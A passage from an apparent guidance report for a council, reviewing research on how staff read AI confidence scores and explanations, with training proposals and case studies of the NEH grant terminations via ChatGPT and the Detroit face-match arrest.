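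| What participants saw | Followed helpful advice | Ignored unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

With highlighting, participants ignored more bad advice. They also seemed to ignore more good advice, although the drop in the share they followed, from 66% to 52%, could be due to chance. If the council's caseworkers behaved the same way, highlighting would make their decisions correct 18 percentage points more often when the model was wrong and 14 points less often when it was right. It would lead to more correct decisions overall only if the model was right in fewer than about 56% of the cases where a caseworker disagreed with it.

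The reminder did best overall, even though it was the same under every answer and did not indicate which ones were wrong. The evidence for it is weak because the improvement only just passed the usual statistical test, Bo and colleagues did not correct for running many such tests, and the reminder brought no clear overall improvement on the jars. People may also stop noticing the reminder after a few days, since it never changes.

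On the law school questions, participants' confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones. A caseworker who feels more confident after reading the model's output may not have judged it well.

### Percentages, labels, words and frequencies

The council could show the same corrected score as "85%", "High", "very likely right" or "85 in 100". Much of the research on these formats comes from medicine, where the number usually describes the risk of an illness or a side effect. The findings may not apply exactly to the chance that a label is right, but percentages and words cause similar difficulties in both cases.

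Percentages are compact and let a manager sort 1,000 complaints. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people's perceptions of a risk varied least when it was given as a percentage, but that percentages also made the risk seem lowest. A caseworker might therefore worry less about a "15%" chance of error than about one written as "15 in 100".

A percentage alone also leaves out what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, criticises statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this reason. It recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", which names the group and the period. "Confidence: 85%" also leaves out what the 85% refers to, which probably helps explain why Warren and colleagues' interviewees interpreted it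 in so many ways.

Grades of high, medium and low are easy to read, but they don't show where one grade ends and the next begins. Fregosi and colleagues point out that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. One council could show "High" beside labels that are right 75% of the time, and another could show it beside labels that are right 95% of the time. A caseworker who moved from one to the other wouldn't notice the difference. Three grades are also too coarse to rank many complaints.

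**Words such as "likely"** feel natural, and their average meanings are fairly orderly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several earlier studies of how people translate such words into probabilities:

| Expression | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Not likely | 21% |

The top three happen to be close to the council's corrected scores of 85%, 70% and 55%. But people vary widely around an average. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. A caseworker who handles emergencies every day might read "possibly urgent" as a stronger warning than a clerk who rarely sees one would.

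One remedy is to use a short standard list of expressions, as doctors and intelligence analysts do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people's interpretations of each of five expressions overlap enough for such a list: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" seems the weakest of these because people interpret it so broadly. The council could avoid the problem by printing the number next to the word.

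Words can also shift people's estimates in the same direction. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of information about side effects and found that people judged the same probability to be higher when it was given in words than in numbers. If that also applied to "very likely right", caseworkers would trust the label too much. But the finding may not carry over, because people may overestimate the chance of side effects due to their unpleasantness, and a correct label isn't unpleasant.

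Confidence scores written as frequencies, such as "85 in 100", have the best direct evidence. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked people without medical training to judge whether photographs of moles showed skin cancer. Participants answered first, then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right on 12 of the 15 images. Each participant saw either no confidence score, the original percentage, a corrected percentage, or the corrected score as a frequency.

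Correcting the percentage made no significant difference to how people relied on the system. Showing the corrected score as a frequency helped them adjust how much they relied on it and made them less inclined to stick with their first answer. So the council could spend weeks correcting its scores and see little benefit if it displayed them as percentages.

Other results for frequencies are less encouraging. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frequencies brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability but didn't improve their decisions. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial on a different kind of problem, interpreting medical tests. Frequencies helped with a single test, but another format worked better for several tests in a row.

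The way a ratio is written also affects how likely an event seems. In the COVID-19 study, "1 in 10" made a risk seem greater than "10 in 100". *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises an older review that found the opposite, that an event seems less likely when the same ratio is written in small numbers. The findings differ on the direction of the effect, but both suggest that the council should not mix "1 in 10" with "15 in 100". If every score is out of 100, caseworkers can at least compare them easily.

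For the heating complaint, the council might write: "Staff checked 100 labels with this score. 85 were right and 15 were wrong." This wording identifies the group of labels, shows that people checked them, and gives the errors as well as the successes. Readers are unlikely to think that 85% of the explanation is true or that the system has verified this particular label. The wording is longer than "85%", and the council would need to test it on its own staff because none of these studies tried it.

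### Misreadings that remain in every format

A better display can show the caseworker what the number refers to, but not whether it is accurate. A score of 85% looks the same whether staff measured it last month or the model simply wrote it. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which any statement of an AI system's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a choice between two options, which is no better than chance. Apparently, seeing any number made the system seem more trustworthy.

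People also tend to treat high confidence as a sign that an answer is right, and low confidence as a sign that it is wrong. Fregosi and colleagues found this with labels, and the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues found a much weaker tendency across labels, percentages and sentences. This is sensible if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, but no format can show which of the answers with a score of 85% are wrong.

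A frequency can also make it easier to forget that the score describes a group. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* advises against the phrase "your risk", because the statistics describe people with similar characteristics and rest on limited information. Likewise, "85 in 100" describes many complaints about different things. If the daughter rings to say her mother has moved in with a neighbour who has heating, the caseworker should change her view of the case, but the score will stay the same.

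Finally, people can understand a probability and still misjudge how much it matters. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review on communicating fracture risk, reports that patients often regard a risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, though it is considered high. Whether a 15% chance of error is acceptable depends on the consequences of the error. It may be acceptable for a complaint about a missed bin collection but not for one about an 81-year-old without heating.

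People seem to take consequences into account, though this doesn't always make their decisions more accurate. In the skin cancer study, participants preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so their willingness to follow the system depended on whether they had first suspected cancer. A caseworker may likewise accept "Urgent" at 60% but resist "Not urgent" at 90%. That can be reasonable, because an unnecessary visit to a warm flat does less harm than leaving a cold tenant to wait.

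In the same study, participants who said they were familiar with probability and statistics seemed more willing to switch to the system's answer. Switching helps only when the system is right, so being more willing to switch isn't necessarily an improvement.

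## What training improves the reading of scores

If caseworkers misread "85%", the council could try teaching them what it means. Practice on many cases with immediate feedback has produced the clearest improvement in experiments so far. Warnings and tutorials have mostly done little, and some have led people to reject good advice.

### Practice with feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores without being told that the scores mislead. Their 200 online participants each played 50 rounds, which took the median participant about nine minutes. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI system had supposedly judged most common and how confident it was. They decided whether the system was right and immediately found out whether their decision was correct. The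 colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them decide.

The system was right half the time in every group, but its scores followed one of four patterns:

| Pattern of scores | Best rule | Correct decisions, rounds 1–10 | Correct decisions, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
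| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. Reversed scores, where high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, were much harder to learn to use. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw them still got no more than 60% of their decisions right, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

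Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

**log-odds the reader believes = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the score shown**

Here *b* is the reader's general trust in the system and *w* is how strongly she responds to the score. After each round, the formula adjusts both numbers according to how far her expectation was from the result. In the group shown scores that were too high, *b* fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. On those averages, a participant would at first treat a score of 60% as a 70% chance of being right, but by the end as about 32%. She would also have learned to take very high scores more seriously. Confident mistakes reduced general trust especially quickly, so a practice set for the council should include some.

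However, the council's scores would be much harder to learn from. Li and Steyvers designed theirs to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so the best rule would be correct 97% of the time. In the council's earlier example, labels scored 95%, 80% and 60% were right 85%, 70% and 55% of the time. More than half the labels are right even at the lowest score, so a caseworker who had to guess "right" or "wrong" would do best to say "right" every time, and she could do that for 50 rounds without learning which labels to check.

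A more useful exercise would show her 20 labels with the same score, ask how many she thinks are right, and then reveal the answer. For labels scored 95%, the answer would typically be 17. Staff could also practise on the hand-labelled complaints they need for correcting the scores. Nobody seems to have tested this version, so the council would have to test it itself.

Feedback is also slower at work. If a caseworker wrongly accepts "not urgent", she may hear about it three weeks later or never. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Their participants could not form their own opinion about the dots, but a caseworker can read the complaint, which gives her another way to notice mistakes.

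The council should also avoid correcting the same problem twice. Suppose staff learn to take ten points off every score, and the software is later updated to show 85% instead of 95%. Staff who still subtract ten points will read the new score as 75%. Staff will need fresh practice whenever the scores change.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

Giving people a notice takes less effort than giving them practice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a notice combined with other support. Participants named the city shown in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, then saw an AI system's answer with a confidence score and could change their own answer. The system was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

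In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, another 126 people first read whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned after each practice photograph whether the answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the system had been overall. Both groups then worked through 30 photographs without feedback.

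The support helped people recognise the problem. The share who noticed that an overconfident system was overconfident rose from 26% to 74%, and the share who noticed underconfidence rose from 29% to 76%. But it didn't reliably improve their answers:

| Average score of a system that was right 70% of the time | Gain in accuracy from its advice, without support | Gain with support |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
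| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who learned that the system was overconfident lost trust in its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before. They took its advice less often (46% of the time, compared with 70%), so they avoided some wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. At the council, a caseworker who hears that "95%" is too high might conclude that the labels are bad, even though 85% of the labels with that score are correct.

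The wording of the notice may have made this worse. To illustrate overconfidence, it described a system that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The notice also didn't explain how to adjust the scores people would see. People received the notice and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced trust.

Accurate scores helped more than any of this support. People with an accurate system gained about 12 points whether or not they received the support, while those with a misleading system gained 7 or 8 even when they knew about the problem. If the council has hand-labelled enough complaints to write the notice "labels marked 95% are right 85% of the time", it could show 85% on the screen instead.

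The later experiment by Li and Steyvers suggests that people can learn to read scores better, not just to distrust misleading ones, if they get enough practice and the scores are informative. Participants had 50 rounds with feedback, compared with 10 in the city study, and the confidence scores they saw varied widely. Scores in the city study stayed within 15 points of the average, which gave people less to learn from. The tasks also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra practice.

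### Tutorials about the system's limits

Many organisations introduce new software through a short tutorial with a few examples and a list of things that can go wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of such a tutorial on 418 British adults. Participants judged an AI system that looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For each of 15 cases, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a picture highlighting the areas that had influenced the prediction.

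One group got no examples in the tutorial. Others got two examples of confident predictions, two of unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group got one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference to people's ratings. Only the version with altered photographs differed from the tutorial without examples in how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and only on some measures. The difference appeared in three of six comparisons for ratings of trust in individual predictions, and in four of six for estimates of the system's accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust showed no lasting difference once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes.

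People's judgement also didn't improve over the 15 cases in the skin cancer study. Participants never learned which predictions were right, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment with the dots. Without feedback, people may have no way to correct their mistakes. A caseworker who accepts 1,000 labels and never hears what happened to the complaints would be in the same position.

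Ventura and colleagues measured people's ratings rather than their decisions. People gave almost the same ratings for how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was. A council that asks its staff "Do you trust the scores?" may therefore learn little about whether staff can use them.

#### Showing where the system is weak

General statements about limits may not help because readers still won't know which label to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) instead told people how well an AI system performed on similar cases. They trained a second program on the system's past mistakes to sort people into groups with similar characteristics, then calculated how often the system had been right for each group.

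In the experiment, 272 Americans judged whether people earned more or less than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
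| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by accepting every prediction. So people can improve on an AI system's answers when they have specific information about each case and get feedback.

Both kinds of number could also mislead. For half of the system's mistakes, the researchers chose cases where the score or the accuracy for similar people was high. People who saw either number followed these wrong predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed wrong predictions with low numbers less often.

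The council could produce similar information from its hand-labelled sample. For example, a caseworker who saw that the model's labels were right for 92% of heating complaints but 70% of noise complaints would have a reason to read the noise complaints more carefully. In the experiment, though, showing accuracy for similar people worked no better than showing an ordinary confidence score, so it may not be worth the extra work if the council already has good scores.

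#### Teaching people about their own limits

An earlier tutorial addressed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate how well they do it. Such people may reject good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. Between two rounds of six questions, some participants worked through four more and saw the right answer and an explanation of any mistake.

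The tutorial made people's estimates of their own results more accurate. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six. But among people who had underrated themselves, the share of correct answers then fell from 73% to 55%. Among those who had overrated themselves, it rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that, after the tutorial, good performers thought they were better than the AI system.

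Luck in the first round is a simpler explanation for part of this. People counted as having underrated themselves if they got more questions right than they thought, so this group included many who had been lucky, and their luck would not usually last. People who overrated themselves had often been unlucky. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as one would expect even without a tutorial. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tutorial does harm, but it also gives the council little reason to spend time on one.

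### Training people to be suspicious

Another kind of training has people look for faults in an AI's advice and explanations. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI system that was right 80% of the time advised them and highlighted the words its advice was based on. Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups did eight exercises. In each, they corrected any highlighting they thought was wrong and said whether the advice was right, then saw what they had missed.

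Accuracy in the trained groups fell from 67% to 63%. When people disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Since the system was better at the task than they were, switching less often led to fewer correct answers. The sessions took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may account for some of the fall.

The choice of exercises probably contributed. The system was wrong in half of them but in only a fifth of the real tasks, so the training made it look much less accurate than it was. A trainer at the council could easily make the same mistake with a slide show of the year's ten most embarrassing labels. Staff would remember them and might start to overrule correct labels. If 15% of labels are wrong, about 3 of every 20 practice cases should be wrong.

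Simply telling people to be careful has also had disappointing results. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, or photographs into real and fake, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice. All of them heard that the AI system was very good but could make errors. Half also heard that errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

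The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Over the whole session, the advice helped the group instructed to be cautious slightly less than the other group, even though caution should have been an advantage during the bad period. The advice raised scores by 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it, on a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing.

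| Change in performance compared with working alone | With the instruction to be cautious | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The smaller benefit from right advice was the only reliable difference in the table. About 80% of the advice was right, so a small loss on right advice mattered more than a small gain on wrong advice. Both groups accepted about the same share of advice overall (77% and 78%), so the instruction barely changed what people did.

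These participants saw no confidence scores, so the instruction might work differently when people have some way to decide what to distrust. In the law school experiment described earlier, a reminder to verify the advice worked better, though the evidence was weak. That reminder appeared with every answer, while Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction at the start. An instruction like "Check 'not urgent' labels where the complaint mentions an elderly person" would probably be more useful than "stay alert", because people would know what to check and when.

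### Natural frequencies and rare emergencies

People often ignore how common something is when they interpret evidence for it, an error known as the *base-rate fallacy*. Practice alone is unlikely to correct this error, but medical educators have a method for it. Behzad and colleagues mention the fallacy as a reason to look for alternatives to probabilities. Doctors and patients face this problem with screening tests for rare diseases, and the council faces it if few complaints are urgent.

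Suppose the supplier gives the council these figures:

- 2% of complaints are urgent.
- The model flags 90% of the urgent complaints.
- The model also flags 5% of the complaints that are not urgent.

How likely is it that a flagged complaint is urgent? Many people would say something close to 90%. The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

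**(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%**

Training in *natural frequencies* replaces the formula with counting:

1. Imagine 1,000 complaints. Of these, 20 are urgent and 980 are not.
2. The model flags 18 of the 20 urgent complaints.
3. It also flags 49 of the 980 others.
4. So there are 67 flags, and 18 of them are right. That is about 27%.

The counts must all come from the same 1,000 complaints. If someone instead adds "90 in 100 urgent complaints" to "5 in 100 others", she will get 90 correct flags out of 95, or about 95%. Her counts are whole numbers, but they leave out how rare urgent complaints are.

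The same exercise can also teach staff to question accuracy and confidence figures. The model is right about 949 of the 1,000 complaints, including 931 that it correctly leaves unflagged, so the supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though nearly three-quarters of the urgent labels are wrong. If the screen showed "Urgent, 90%" beside each of the 67 flags, staff should ask where the 90% came from. It might be the share of urgent complaints that the model catches, rather than the chance that a flag is right.

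A flag that is right 27% of the time can still be very useful. Staff who check all 67 flagged complaints will find 18 emergencies, or about one in every four checks. If they checked complaints at random, they would need about 50 checks to find one. Sampling the unflagged complaints is still worthwhile because two of them are emergencies.

Trainers can then change only the number of urgent complaints, for example to 200 of the 1,000 in a week of severe cold. The model flags 180 of these and 40 of the other 800, so 180 of 220 flags are right, about 82%. The model hasn't changed, but someone who had only memorised "about a quarter of flags are right" would be badly wrong that week.

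Staff would learn this slowly from ordinary practice, because 50 randomly chosen complaints would contain only about three flags, of which perhaps one would be right. The council could show staff a separate set of 50 flags, of which about 13 should be right, as long as it explained that the set contained only flags.

There is also some evidence that the method's benefit lasts. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) used a computer tutorial to teach students either to turn percentages into counts or to put them into Bayes' formula. Students who learned to use counts improved more and kept more of the improvement when retested weeks later. However, they were solving written problems that supplied all the necessary figures. A caseworker handling complaints would have to recognise this kind of problem and know the figures before the method could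 help her.

### The legal duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act requires a council in an EU country to provide some kind of training in *AI literacy*, which includes the knowledge and skills to use AI systems in an informed way and an awareness of their risks. Unlike the duties in Articles 13 and 14, this one isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it applies even if sorting heating complaints is not a high-risk use.

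The Omnibus changed this duty but kept it binding. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its text on 16 June. According to 9am.works, a site for freelancers, the core sentence now requires providers and deployers to take steps that help their staff become AI-literate. The duty also covers others who act on their behalf. AI Campus (2026), in *EU AI Act*, explains that organisations don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls the new version an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

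A general course on AI might therefore satisfy the law without helping anyone to read a score. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played training as a language model. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group of 133. These self-ratings don't show that they would interpret "Urgent, 85%" any better. The council could meet its duty by training staff on the scores they actually see, and should keep a record of that training.

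### A training plan for the council

None of these experiments followed real staff over months. The participants were online volunteers or students, and most finished in a single session of less than an hour. Peters and Scharlau held two sessions, but these were less than ten days apart, and only the second included the instruction to be cautious. It is therefore unknown whether a caseworker would still read scores correctly in the third month, when the queue is long and most labels have turned out to be right.

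The plan below takes about two hours at the start. It assumes the council has already corrected its scores, because accurate scores helped people more than warnings about inaccurate ones. It leaves out fault-finding exercises and general advice to be sceptical.

| Element | What staff do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the score means (10 minutes) | Learn that "85%" is the share of such labels that were right when staff checked them, and that the system hasn't verified this label | Untested |
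| Practice with feedback (50 minutes) | Judge 50 hand-labelled complaints, with the usual share of wrong labels, and see the right answer after each | Tested with non-experts, but on simpler tasks with far more informative scores |
| Guessing the number of errors (20 minutes) | Estimate how many of 20 labels with the same score are right, then see the result | Untested |
| Rare emergencies (30 minutes) | Work out by counting that 18 of 67 flags are right, then repeat with 200 urgent complaints | Borrowed from medical risk communication and the teaching of statistics |
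| Accuracy by type of complaint (on the screen) | See how often labels were right for heating, noise and so on | Tested with non-experts, as information beside each case |
| Monthly feedback (15 minutes) | Review 10 recent complaints whose outcome is known, including some that staff accepted without question | Untested |

The council could test the plan by training half its caseworkers in January and the rest in April. In March, it would give both halves the same kind of complaints and count how many wrong labels they correct and how many right labels they keep. If each half saw 225 wrong labels, a difference of less than about nine percentage points in the share corrected could easily be chance. With only a few caseworkers in each half, the council should want a larger difference before crediting the training, because one unusually careful person could account for much of the result.

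## Explanations and scores in government and police use

In April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. They chose many of them using nearly the same kind of record as the council's, with a language model's label and short explanation but no confidence score. Grantees sued, and the case made the spreadsheets and the officials' sworn testimony public. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes the process in detail.

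### Screening the humanities grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion or discrimination. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium or low connection to DEI and related subjects, or as "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the president's office, took over the review. Neither had any experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

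Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

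The lead plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), has published a list of the court exhibits. The list quotes another instruction from the prompt, which told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Some answers in the opinion use them, and one about the plastics industry is nearly 180 characters long. Either ChatGPT ignored parts of the prompt or Fox used more than one version.

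Several different totals appear in the case, and they are easy to confuse:

| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants from the Biden years on a list that Cavanaugh sent to NEH on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that survived |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE identified as related to DEI and terminated for that reason |

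The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, so the 1,057 is not a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers. According to ACLS, Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, which made a grant rated "low" look the same as one rated "high".

### Explanations that looked wrong

Many of the explanations were odd enough for a reader without technical training to question them:

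| Grant | Main reason for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion | It creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Digitising historical books with movable flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

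The whaling museum's own description included the word "inclusive", so a reader could see that the explanation was based on that word and judge it a poor reason. Some of these answers may be defensible, because a single word may be enough if a grant only has to relate "at all" to an undefined idea.

One reader, Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, did object, though he hadn't been told that ChatGPT had written the reasons in the spreadsheet. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project where the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. When lawyers later showed him the explanation for the flap books, he agreed that it mischaracterised the grant. So the explanations helped someone who knew the subject to notice mistakes.

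In the same email, he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's, and Cavanaugh testified that both he and Fox had rejected the recommendation. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a case in which he had disagreed with an explanation and kept the grant.

This differs from the overreliance in the earlier experiments because Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate. A far-fetched explanation of how a concert recording relates to DEI gives someone who wants accurate labels a reason to doubt the label, but a person looking for grounds to cancel the grant may accept it. Better training in how to read explanations would not have fixed this problem.

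### What the stored text proved

A year later, the explanations became important evidence in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to a summary by the law firm LCW, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), the court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the notices.

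ChatGPT gave different labels to two grants for veterans. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that the project recognised their contributions. The other brought together veterans and residents of West Texas to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered "No", with the stored explanation "This initiative focuses on veterans." That is equally true of the first project, so it can't account for the different labels. McMahon concluded that the difference was the first project's focus on Asian Americans.

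That conclusion is plausible, but the two descriptions also differed in other ways, so confirming it would take a deletion test like those described earlier. Elsewhere, McMahon went further and wrote that in hundreds of cases the explanation made clear that ChatGPT had chosen the label solely because of a protected trait, such as race or gender. The explanations can't support that claim about the model, because ChatGPT had to answer "Yes" or "No" first and the visible explanation could only justify the label afterwards.

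However, the ruling doesn't depend on what happened inside ChatGPT. Fox copied the explanations into the spreadsheets he used to select grants, and he defended some of them under oath. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. Fox agreed that it counted as DEI, saying it was "focused on a singular race". He had adopted the explanation as his own reason, whether or not it was faithful to the model.

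The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. A council that cancelled a repair based on an explanation field would probably get a similar response if it blamed the model.

The grantees did not see these explanations when they lost their money. The standard letter told them that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. A scholar who wanted to argue that her project had nothing to do with DEI would not have learned from the letter that this was the issue. (Several laws require organisations to give people more specific reasons, as described earlier.)

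Even the court did not get the explanations at first. The government produced 27 documents, none of which disclosed the criteria for choosing grants or the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence. Storing explanations therefore makes a decision easier to examine only if outsiders can find out that they exist and obtain them. The council should also keep the prompt and the model version, because an answer such as "Yes" is hard to interpret without the question.

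### Which faults belonged to the explanation field

It would be easy to blame the whole affair on a bad explanation field, but most of the faults were elsewhere:

| Source of the fault | What went wrong | Would a better explanation field have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation field | It was very short, came after the label and did not have to quote the description | Yes, by making weak reasons easier to spot |
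| Prompt | It asked about any relation to DEI, without a definition, on the basis of a short description | Only by revealing the problem |
| Review | Fox and Cavanaugh did not act on obvious errors | Only if someone had been obliged to respond to objections |
| Authority | DOGE made decisions that Congress had assigned to NEH's chair | No |
| Purpose | Officials cancelled grants because of their viewpoint and their connection with particular groups | No |

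The Colfax documentary is the clearest example of the last row. The model's explanation was that the film explored an event with a significant effect on Black civil rights. That statement is accurate, easy to understand and relevant to the question. A longer explanation with quotations would have been even better, but it would not have made the termination constitutional.

A confidence score wouldn't have helped much either. "Yes, 95%" could at best have meant that ChatGPT was probably right that the project had some connection with DEI. Nobody could have learned from it how strong the connection was, or whether it was a lawful reason to cancel the grant. A council that asks whether a complaint "relates at all to vulnerability" would have the same problem, since almost every complaint about heating relates to vulnerability in some way.

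### A face match in Detroit

Police have treated the output of face recognition systems as more certain than it was. In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The following year, an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs for faces similar to one in a still from the shop's security video. One result was an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

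Kashmir Hill reported Williams's case in *The New York Times* in 2020, in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The search software would have given the examiner a set of candidates with confidence scores. The detectives are known to have received only a report containing Williams's photograph, which warned in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" and did not give them grounds for an arrest. They may never have seen a confidence score, and the photograph apparently persuaded them without one, despite the warning.

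Before the arrest, the police also showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who worked for the shop, and she picked him out. Her choice seemed to confirm the match, but it added little independent evidence because she had not seen the theft. She had only watched the same security video from which the examiner had taken the image. If Williams looked enough like the thief for the software to confuse them, she could confuse them for the same reason.

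These scores come from software that measures how similar two faces are. They are not a language model's statement about its own answer, so research on verbalised confidence doesn't show how accurate they are. The probability that two photographs show the same person depends on how many people were in the search and whether the thief was among them, so a similarity score doesn't measure that probability. If the software wrongly matched only one face in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would still produce about 49 false matches, however high their scores.

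The need for a check that doesn't repeat the first judgement carries over to the council's model. If the model labels a complaint "not urgent" and a caseworker reads only the explanation before agreeing, she is in much the same position as the contractor. The case also suggests that a warning has little effect if staff can ignore it. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one. This ban is easier to enforce than advice to treat a match with caution.

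### Sorting responses to a consultation

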